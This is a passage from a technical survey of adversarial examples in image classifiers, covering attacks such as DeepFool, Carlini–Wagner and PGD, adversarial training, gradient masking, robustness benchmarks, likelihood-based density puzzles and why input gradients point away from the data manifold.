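### Stopping at the boundary

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the shortest way across instead. If a score $f$ is linear and changes sign at the boundary, the $L_2$ distance to the boundary is exactly $|f(x)| / \|\nabla f\|_2$. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear, steps to where the boundary would then be,

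$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\, \nabla f(x),$$

and repeats from the new point until the label changes. With several classes, it computes the distance to each rival class from the difference between the two scores and the difference between their gradients, and heads for the nearest. The procedure tends to land exactly on the boundary, so at the end DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2%. It usually needed fewer than three iterations.

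In the two-value example, the first step has length $0.8/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.36$ and reaches $(0.32, 0.16)$, where the margin is still 0.20 because of curvature. The second step reaches $(0.46, 0.13)$, just past the boundary.

DeepFool does not guarantee the shortest perturbation. The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed searches for it more directly, at a much higher cost. For a chosen wrong class $t$ it minimises

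$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big),$$

where the $Z_i$ are the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second measures how far the target class trails its strongest rival, and it stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. Setting $\kappa = 0$ therefore puts the result at the boundary, and a larger $\kappa$ puts it deeper inside the wrong class. If the weight $c$ is too small, the label never changes. If it is too large, the search rushes across and settles for an unnecessarily large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ by binary search, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

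When the attack targeted the easiest wrong class, its average $L_2$ perturbation was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool on the same networks. So an image just past the boundary may still be several times further from the original than necessary.

These are the end points in the two-value example, with the exact shortest perturbation standing in for a perfect Carlini–Wagner search:

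| Attack | End point $(u, v)$ | $L_2$ distance moved | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | +0.30 |
| PGD, two steps | (0.50, 0) | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| PGD, four steps | (0.50, −0.50) | 0.71 | −0.70 |
| DeepFool | (0.47, 0.13) | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| Carlini–Wagner, $\kappa = 0$ | (0.38, −0.08) | 0.39 | 0 |

### Why the stopping point matters for density

On CIFAR-10, an attack that uses the full budget of 8/255 on every value moves the image an $L_2$ distance of 1.74, about ten times the Carlini–Wagner average. If such images lie far from the data, the size of the budget may be the only reason. The nearest error could be much closer to the original, in a region where natural images are more common. At the boundary, the classifier's top scores are nearly tied, so a density estimate that uses those scores may respond to the near-tie. A detector tuned to full-budget examples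 can also miss boundary examples, and vice versa. Researchers who make a claim about density therefore need to specify the attack, the budget and the stopping rule, and ideally compare the attacked images with randomly perturbed images at the same distance from the originals.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded early on that FGSM produces overly perturbed images that are unlikely to occur in the test data. They had trained four networks for five more passes through the data on adversarial examples. With FGSM examples, the error on unaltered test images rose in all four networks, in one CIFAR-10 network from 11.5% to 21.2%. With DeepFool examples, it stayed level or fell slightly.

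That's plausible, but they did not measure density, and their experiments suggest another reason. When they magnified DeepFool's perturbations, some digits actually changed class, such as a 1 that became a 7. Training on those images with the old labels teaches the network mistakes, however common or rare the images are. The comparison also put FGSM at a disadvantage. They used the same $\varepsilon$ for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so most perturbations were larger than necessary. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the FGSM perturbations were typically about five times as large as DeepFool's in $L_2$, and two to three times as large in $L_\infty$, the norm FGSM works in.

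### Training against an attack

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples equally, and generated new examples as the network changed. This reduced their maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network still made a mistake, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%.

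The improvement may not extend to other attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained their own networks on FGSM examples and found that, for large budgets, they had no robustness to PGD. The networks had overfitted to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. The two-value classifier fails in the same way, because it is right at the one corner FGSM reaches but wrong at another corner of the same square. For small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD found similar examples, and training on FGSM worked reasonably well.

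Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum gives weights that keep the average worst-case loss low. Each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting images. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the perturbation as fixed during that adjustment, provided that the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for ReLU networks attacked with PGD, so the case for the method rests on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily anyway.

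If the inner maximum were computed exactly and the loss were small, no permitted perturbation of those images could fool the network. PGD finds a lower bound on that maximum, so the guarantee holds only if PGD is nearly as good as any attack.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD at a budget of eight brightness levels, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under attack, its accuracy was 56.1% for FGSM, 50.0% for seven-step PGD and 45.8% for twenty-step PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by ten percentage points. Very small networks failed to learn when trained against PGD and assigned every image to the same class. Adversarial training also changes both the direction and the size of the input gradient.

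### Watching PGD step by step

Most tests record only whether PGD succeeded. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the whole path of a 20-step attack for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The images came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the networks shared one small convolutional design. Their accuracies were:

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
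|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss rose along similar curves for the two adversarially trained networks and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this small gap with the 60-percentage-point gap in accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and concludes that loss curves do not reliably reveal robustness. But the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks are about equally robust, so one would expect the curves to be similar.

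The result on gradients is more reliable. At the first step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 means they point the same way) averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network was slightly more robust even at the smaller budget, so a steady gradient direction is not a sign of robustness.

Durgule found that the networks differed most clearly in how many steps the attack needed. The ordinary network's failures were concentrated at the first update, a move of only 0.025 per pixel from the random start. For those images, the other 19 updates mostly just raised the loss. Failures on the network trained at 0.1 were spread across the updates, and many images survived all 20 on the network trained at 0.2. This measure is by definition close to robust accuracy, since both depend on how many images survive to the end. One small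 design and one dataset are also a narrow basis for general conclusions.

### When a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable, because anyone can check the altered image, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example that exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on a network's true robustness, which can be much lower.

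One common reason iterative attacks fail is gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the model's errors in place but makes the gradient useless for finding them. Suppose the correct class leads by 6 points in a two-class network. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to that lead has a size of $1/(1+e^6)$, or about 0.0025, which is enough for an attack to follow. Multiplying all the scores by 20 preserves ties, so the decision boundary and every adversarial example stay where they were. But the lead is now 120, and the derivative is about $10^{-52}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

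Defensive distillation, which trains a second network to match the softened outputs of a first, worked much like this. As a side effect, this training inflated the scores, and the standard attacks failed. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the scores back down and made two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

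*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three sources of gradient masking. First, gradients can vanish, or explode in defences that run a network many times. Second, a defence may "shatter" the gradient with an operation that has no useful derivative. Third, it may randomise the network or its input so that the gradient changes from one run to the next. An attacker can often get round shattering by substituting a smooth approximation for the operation, and randomisation by averaging the gradient over many runs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used attacks tailored to the three types to circumvent seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year.

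### Current robustness figures

Tailoring an attack to each defence takes time and skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, put together a standard test, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and uses the ordinary loss;
- the same method with a loss based on ratios of score differences, which multiplying all the scores by 20 would not affect;
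- FAB, which looks for a small perturbation that reaches the boundary;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining them helps because some attacks fail badly on particular networks where at least one of the others works.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank defences by this test and by any stronger attack that others report. They generally exclude networks that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop, because such features often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. As of spring 2026, the best known results against $L_\infty$ attacks were:

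| Images and budget | Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best on the leaderboard | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' approach has barely dropped since 2017, which is unusual for a defence of that period. The most robust CIFAR-10 network, from 2024, was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. It still loses 20 percentage points of accuracy to perturbations that change each pixel by at most eight brightness steps.

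Four other published defences on RobustBench did much worse, keeping between 0% and 1.35% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One network scored 71.28% on it, then fell to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made for a related network. Certainty requires a proof that no permitted perturbation works, and networks with such proofs have had lower accuracy. One network on the list has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and keeps 32.64% under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

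## What low density means, and how classifiers behave there

Saying that adversarial examples lie in "low-density regions" may mean that the data distribution puts very little probability per unit volume there, that the examples are far from the data manifold, or that they fall outside the typical set, which is roughly where samples from the distribution land. These conditions often occur together but don't have to, and none of them guarantees that a classifier will make a mistake.

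### Density, distance and typicality

The probability that a sample falls in a small region is approximately the density there times the region's volume. In high dimensions, so much more volume lies far from any given point than near it that samples may almost never fall where the density is highest.

A Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ directions has its highest density at the mean. But a sample's squared distance from the mean is a sum of $d$ terms that average 1, so nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$. With 784 dimensions, that distance is 28, give or take 0.7. The density at the mean is about $10^{170}$ times the density at a typical sample, yet samples almost never land near the mean. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) centres such a Gaussian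 on a plain grey image and shows that its samples never resemble that image.

The typical set contains the points whose log-density is close to the average for samples:

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $H$, the entropy, is the average of $-\log p$ and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. For the Gaussian, this gives a thin shell of radius $\sqrt{d}$. By this definition, as *SCOPED* (2025) points out, a point can be atypical because its density is too high.

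Data that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold have no ordinary density. For example, a curve in a plane has no area, so the density of data on it would have to be infinite on the curve and zero everywhere else. Adding a little noise in every direction makes the density finite, but its value off the manifold then depends on the amount of noise.

Suppose the data form a line in a plane, blurred by noise. The density is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 along the line ($u$) and 0.01 across it ($v$):

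$$\log p(u,v) = \text{constant} - \frac{u^2}{2} - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 0.01^2}.$$

From the centre, a step of 0.1 along the line lowers the log-density by 0.005. The same step across the line lowers it by 50, which divides the density by about $5 \times 10^{21}$. With noise of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the step across would lower the log-density by 5,000. A step of 10 along the line also lowers the log-density by 50, so a point exactly on the manifold can have the same density as a point ten noise widths away from it.

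A version with as many dimensions as an MNIST digit separates all three notions. Let 10 directions have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 774 a standard deviation of 0.01:

| Point | Log-density relative to the peak | Distance from the manifold | In the typical set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 0 | 0 | No, too dense |
| An ordinary sample | −392 | 0.28 | Yes |
| The same sample with the noise removed | −5 | 0 | No, too dense |
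| The same sample after a random step of length 1.7 | about −14,700 | 1.7 | No, not dense enough |
| A point on the manifold, 28 from the mean | −392 | 0 | Yes, but no sample falls near it |

The last row shows a weakness of the definition, which requires only that a point have the right density. A point can have that density in a region where samples from the distribution almost never fall.

### Foreign images with higher likelihoods

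For real images, the density has to come from a generative model, which learns to produce new data resembling its training data. Some of these models can also compute the density of any input, usually called its likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that using low likelihood to recognise foreign inputs can fail badly.

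Nalisnick et al. trained Glow, a model that turns images into Gaussian noise by a reversible transformation, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in each image, that difference makes the density of the house numbers about $10^{994}$ times higher. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned a higher density to the house numbers. Under Glow, images of a single colour had an even higher density, at 0.59 bits. Yet Glow never generated anything that looked like a house number.

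Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's images of house numbers vary less, so they lie nearer the middle, where a Gaussian's density is highest. Reducing an image's contrast raised its likelihood, as this explanation predicts. A model trained on SVHN did not show the reverse effect of assigning higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

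The 2019 paper proposed typicality as the explanation, along with a test that rejects inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low. The test worked in several of the difficult cases, but its results on the same pair of image collections could vary drastically between generative models.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) emphasize the role of volume in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. For example, a model could mix two Gaussians in three dimensions, one wide in two directions and the other wide in only one. If the narrower Gaussian supplies one sample in a million and the thin directions are a billionth as wide as the wide ones, its peak is still about 1,000 times as dense as the other's. Simple images can likewise have a high likelihood because they occupy a lower-dimensional region with almost no volume. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept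 an input only if both its likelihood and the estimated dimension around it are high enough.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an exact decomposition. For a data distribution $P$, a foreign distribution $Q$ and a model $p_\theta$, the model's average log-likelihood on its own data minus that on foreign data is

$$D(Q\|p_\theta) - D(P\|p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P),$$

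where $D$ measures how badly the model fits each distribution. If the foreign images have much lower entropy than the data, the difference can be negative even for a model that fits its own data perfectly. When Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to the house numbers, a standard deviation of about 0.01 was enough to move nearly all of them below the CIFAR-10 photographs in likelihood.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, behave the same way. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, 2024) steered several of these models towards the images they assign the highest density and got blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and an image's likelihood correlated almost perfectly with how much the image file could be compressed.

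More recent density estimates also challenge the typical-set and manifold descriptions of images. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, estimated the densities of 50,000 greyscale ImageNet images of 64 × 64 pixels. The densest was about $10^{14{,}000}$ times as dense as the least dense, whereas images in a thin shell would all have nearly equal densities. Small objects on blank backgrounds had high densities, and detailed textures had low ones. The local dimension around an image also varied, from very low to nearly the full 4,096, so a single manifold of fixed dimension describes the images poorly. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave almost identical densities, though they could share a bias.

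Because the range is so wide, a single density threshold is of little use for recognising adversarial examples. A perturbation could enormously reduce the density of a smooth photograph and still leave it higher than that of an unaltered picture of gravel. Comparing an attacked image's density with that of its original makes more sense.

### Why classifiers stay confident far from the data

A classifier's confidence depends on the scores it gives each class, not on the density of data around the input. With two classes, the softmax formula gives the winning class a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is its lead in score. In a linear classifier, this lead grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. If the lead is 2 at some point, the confidence there is 88%. Ten times as far from the boundary, the lead is 20 and the confidence is 99.9999998%, whether or not there are any data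 nearby.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks behave in the same way. Start from almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$:

1. The network's linear regions are convex and finite in number. A straight path that leaves one cannot re-enter it, so the path eventually stays in one region for good.
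2. Within that region, every class score changes at a constant rate.
3. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rate, one pulls ahead of all the others without limit, and its confidence approaches 100%.

The theorem needs unlimited space, and valid images have pixel values between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested noise images within the valid range, which they made from random values or shuffled pixels and then smoothed. They applied PGD to these images as well, with a budget of 0.3, to raise the confidence as far as possible. The average confidence of normally trained networks was:

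| Training data | Test images | Noise images | Noise images after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

So networks are often too confident on noise, but near-certainty within the valid range may take a gradient search.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested MNIST classifiers on more extreme noise. Each of their 10,000 inputs consisted of 784 independent Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1, and they counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the inputs, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression made errors on 59.8%, so the effect doesn't require depth. About half the values in these inputs are negative, and a typical input has about the same Euclidean norm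 as an all-white image, so these inputs are much further from the digits than ordinary adversarial examples are.

Their RBF network made no errors on this noise, because its outputs fall towards zero as inputs move away from the learned prototypes. That also explains why its confidence in its mistakes after FGSM was only about 1%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Confidence can be this low because the ten outputs need not add up to 100%. Hein and colleagues proved a similar result for RBF networks with a softmax, which give every class nearly the same probability far from the training data. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that RBF networks generalise poorly and that deep versions were hard to train. The FGSM result also shows that low confidence makes a mistake easier to catch but does not correct it.

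*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) makes ordinary networks less confident far from the data by adding an extra class that provably overtakes the real ones there. Adversarial examples lie close to the originals, though, so that guarantee may not help with them. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on the highest-confidence inputs that PGD could find near them. Although this training included no adversarial examples, average confidence on them fell from 100% to 37% for SVHN and to 63% for CIFAR-10. Training on the noise images alone made almost no difference. The result suggests that overconfidence away from the data contributes to confident adversarial errors, but some of the drop could come from gradient masking.

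*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proves that a model has no adversarial examples if it fits its training data perfectly, its output varies continuously with the input, and it is unsure about every input far from the training data. Gal and Smith count a mistake as adversarial only if the model is confident in it. Close to a training input, the output can hardly change, and further away the model is never confident. A model could meet these conditions trivially by being unsure about every new input, so Gal and Smith also require it to be unaffected by every change that leaves the data distribution the same, such as shifting an object sideways. No practical image classifier comes close to meeting all these conditions.

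### Leaving the data is not enough

Random noise also moves inputs off the data distribution, but it rarely changes their classification. In the 784-dimensional Gaussian example, a random step of length 1.7 lowers the log-density by about 14,000, because almost all of the step is perpendicular to the manifold. Any step with the same perpendicular length lowers the log-density by the same amount on average, regardless of its direction within the 774 perpendicular dimensions.

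The effect on a classifier, by contrast, depends heavily on the step's direction. With 784 inputs, a step along $w$ typically changes a linear score $w \cdot x$ 28 times as much as a random step of the same length. If $w$ also points mostly across the manifold, the two altered images are about equally improbable, but only the one shifted along $w$ is likely to have crossed the decision boundary. Random noise would need a length of about 48 to change the score as much, but no two valid MNIST images are more than 28 apart.

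Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved the general form of this for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. The noise needed to change the label is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) makes the same comparison for classifiers in general, between the shortest step in a random direction that changes the label and the shortest such step in any direction.

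The experiments fit this. Two of Szegedy and colleagues' networks withstood noise ten times as strong as the noise that moved Kim and Yoon's images of house numbers to much lower densities. The factor of ten is only a rough guide because the images and models differ.

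## Why the gradient points away from the data

Nearly every direction in input space leads away from the data, so even a gradient unrelated to the data would almost certainly point away from them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, counted the directions in which images vary using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. On CIFAR-10, the first 98 of 3,072 components account for 90% of the variance, and the first 216 account for 95%. On MNIST, which has 784 components, the corresponding counts are 86 and 153. These counts exceed the usual estimates of manifold dimension because a curved manifold bends through more directions than it has dimensions. Even so, a random direction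 has on average 97% of its squared length outside the first 98 components of CIFAR-10.

A trained model's input gradient need not be random, though. The input gradient of a linear score is its weight vector, and each step of gradient descent adds a combination of training images to that vector. If the weights start at zero and the images lie in a linear subspace, the weights stay in that subspace, so a perturbation perpendicular to it doesn't change the score. The number of perpendicular directions is therefore not enough to explain why a network's gradient has a component that points away from the data.

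### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues proved that one source is the random weights a network starts with. Their network has $d$ inputs, $m$ hidden ReLU neurons and a single score, whose sign is the class:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x).$$

The entries of each $w_i$ are initially random Gaussians with variance $1/d$. Each output weight $u_i$ is randomly either $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and stays fixed. The training images all lie in a linear subspace $P$ with $d-\ell$ dimensions, which leaves $\ell$ dimensions perpendicular to it.

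For one training image $x$, the derivative of the score with respect to $w_i$ is $u_i x$ if the neuron is active (its input is positive) and zero otherwise. Every update to $w_i$ is therefore a combination of training images and lies in $P$. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, keeps its random starting value throughout training. Since $\hat w_i \cdot x = 0$ for every image $x$ in $P$, $\hat w_i$ has no effect on the scores of these images, and so none on the training loss or test accuracy. But it does affect the neuron's input once a perturbation moves an image out of $P$.

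At an input $x_0$ in $P$ with $k$ active neurons, the part of the input gradient perpendicular to $P$ satisfies

$$\big\| \Pi_{P^\perp} \nabla_x N(x_0) \big\|_2 \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random starting weights. The symbol $\Pi_{P^\perp}$ means "keep only the part perpendicular to $P$". The proof is short:

1. The perpendicular part of the gradient is the sum of $u_i \hat w_i$ over the active neurons.
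2. Whether a neuron is active at $x_0$ depends only on the part of its weights inside $P$, so the $\hat w_i$ in this sum are still independent random vectors. Each of the sum's $\ell$ entries has variance $k/(md)$.
3. The squared length is therefore about $k\ell/(md)$, and it is very unlikely to be less than half that.

If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in their first 98 components, $\ell$ would be 2,974. With half the neurons active, the bound is 0.49 and the typical length is about 0.70. If the score were 1 and the slope stayed constant, a step of length 1.4 perpendicular to all the data would change the class. That step is short compared with an input whose entries have size 1, which has length 55.

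The slope might not stay constant, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation that provably works:

$$z = -\alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(N(x_0)) \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\, \hat w_i, \qquad \|z\|_2 \le 8\sqrt{2}\; |N(x_0)| \; \frac{m}{k'} \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}.$$

Here $\alpha > 0$ sets the length, and $k'$ is the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to the score. Suppose the score is positive. The sum contains every neuron's own $\hat w_i$, so moving along $z$ raises the input of each neuron with a negative output weight and lowers the input of each neuron with a positive one. Different neurons' random vectors overlap only slightly if $\ell$ is much larger than $m$. The active neurons with negative output weights are then enough to flip the score's sign.

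Apart from its sign and length, $z$ is the same for every input. The input gradient has a different direction because it includes only the neurons active at that input, so the theorem does not prove that a gradient step would flip the sign.

The constants in this theorem are poor. It requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which allows at most eight hidden neurons in the CIFAR-10 example. If a quarter of the neurons count towards $k'$, the bound on the perturbation's length for a score of 1 is 46, almost the length of the input. But the theorem does establish that the perturbation's length is at most proportional to the score when $\ell/d$ and $k'/m$ stay fixed. The length of the input, by comparison, grows with $\sqrt{d}$. For the training images closest to the boundary, the score grows only logarithmically with $d$, because the training gradients become negligible once the score passes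 that level. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also proves that two-layer networks trained on such data are almost linear in directions perpendicular to the subspace, which makes the simple estimate from the gradient more credible.

The proof also assumes that:

- the network has two layers, and only the first is trained;
- the data lie exactly in a linear subspace;
- training uses ordinary gradient descent, on the whole dataset or in batches, without regularisation.

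The first assumption is partly a convenience. In a deeper network with a fully connected first layer, first-layer updates are still combinations of training inputs, so the perpendicular weights still keep their starting values, although the bounds no longer follow. Convolutional networks are a bigger problem because a first-layer filter processes only small patches. Patches of natural images vary in practically every direction the filter can respond to, so few if any of its weights would keep their starting values. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

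### Smaller starting weights and regularisation

If leftover random weights cause the large perpendicular gradient, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved that when the starting weights have standard deviation $\beta$, the perpendicular gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$, with the same high probability. Reducing $\beta$ from the standard $1/\sqrt{d}$ to $1/(d\sqrt{2})$ lowers this bound to at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the slope stayed that low, a perturbation would have to be about as long as the input to change the score by 1.

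$L_2$ regularisation has the same effect more gradually. It adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \|w_i\|^2$ to the loss. The data loss has no gradient with respect to the perpendicular weights $\hat w_i$, so each training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, they halve about every 14,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor made the networks more robust to PGD attacks, both unrestricted ones and those restricted to directions perpendicular to the data subspace. It made almost no difference to robustness against attacks confined to the subspace, as the theory predicts.

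However, engineers routinely train image classifiers with $L_2$ regularisation, and those classifiers are still easy to attack, so leftover random weights can hardly be the whole explanation. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) raise a related objection in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. If training on a logistic loss continues long enough, the trained part of the weights grows without limit while the leftover part stays the same size, so the leftover part's influence vanishes. They attribute its effect to finite training and large starting weights.

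Their own model gives each cluster of images a small random shift off the common subspace. On this account, a two-layer network trained to convergence learns these shifts, and with them the off-data part of its gradient. The shifts act as extra bias terms that are harmless on natural inputs, but an attacker can exploit them with an $L_\infty$ perturbation that shrinks towards zero as the number of off-manifold dimensions grows.

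### Two circles in 500 dimensions

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue from the amount of space around the data. A classifier that withstands every perturbation up to $\varepsilon$ must be right throughout a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the data manifold. However few dimensions the manifold has, the tube has as many as the input space. For a two-dimensional manifold of area $A$ and $n$ training points, the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around those points fill at most

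$$\frac{2\pi \varepsilon^2 n}{d\,A}$$

of the tube. One of their artificial datasets consists of two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart, with 450 training points. Balls of radius 1 around the points cover both squares completely. In 502 dimensions, though, they fill at most 0.7% of the tube.

Adversarial training directly constrains a network only inside such balls. Networks trained against PGD with a budget of 1 on these squares still had adversarial examples at smaller budgets, and the examples got closer to the data as codimension rose. Training on 6,498 points instead of 450 helped.

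A second dataset has two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, one for each class. As Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added dimensions, ordinary networks became steadily less robust, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, got nearly all the same attacked inputs right. Moving a point a distance $h$ out of the plane of the circles adds $h^2$ to its squared distance from every training point, so its nearest neighbour stays the same. High codimension therefore makes errors possible but not inevitable. The circles lie in the plane of two coordinate axes, so first-layer weights for all the other coordinates receive no updates. This is the situation in Melamed and colleagues' proof, and it probably explains at least part of the networks' loss of robustness.

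Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between each FGSM perturbation and the normal space, which contains all the directions perpendicular to the circle at that point. They take the small angles as evidence that adversarial perturbations lead off the manifold. Random directions make a useful comparison:

| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
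|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

With 500 extra directions, the perturbations were slightly less perpendicular to the data than chance would make them. With one extra direction, they were far more perpendicular than chance would make them, but the only perpendicular direction in that case is the radius, which leads straight to the other circle. Any good classifier's gradient should point that way, so these angles are weak evidence that training turns gradients away from the data.

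### Gradients on real photographs

Real images vary a little in every direction, so no subspace contains them exactly. In 2020, Li, Cheng and colleagues, in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, proposed that trained networks "leak" most of their gradient into directions in which the data hardly vary. They measured the share of a gradient $g$ that falls in the first $n$ principal components $v_1, \dots, v_n$:

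$$\alpha_n(g) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g \cdot v_i)^2}{\|g\|_2^2}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the first 300 principal components hold 97% of the images' variation. A random direction would have 9.8% of its squared length in these components, but the gradients of two ordinary convolutional networks, a DenseNet and a Wide-ResNet, had on average only 4.0% and 5.6%. The smallest adversarial perturbations Li and colleagues found had almost the same shares as the gradients at every $n$, so the attacks get their direction from the gradient.

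Leftover random weights alone would not push the share below chance, because they would contribute roughly the random share and training would add to the part inside the data subspace. Something must make these networks especially sensitive to fine detail, whether the convolutional architecture or what they learn. Learning seems to play a part, since the share in the main components was low before training, peaked after the first pass through the data and then declined for the rest of training. Li and colleagues conclude that networks first learn to classify by large-scale features and later find small-scale ones that also predict the label.

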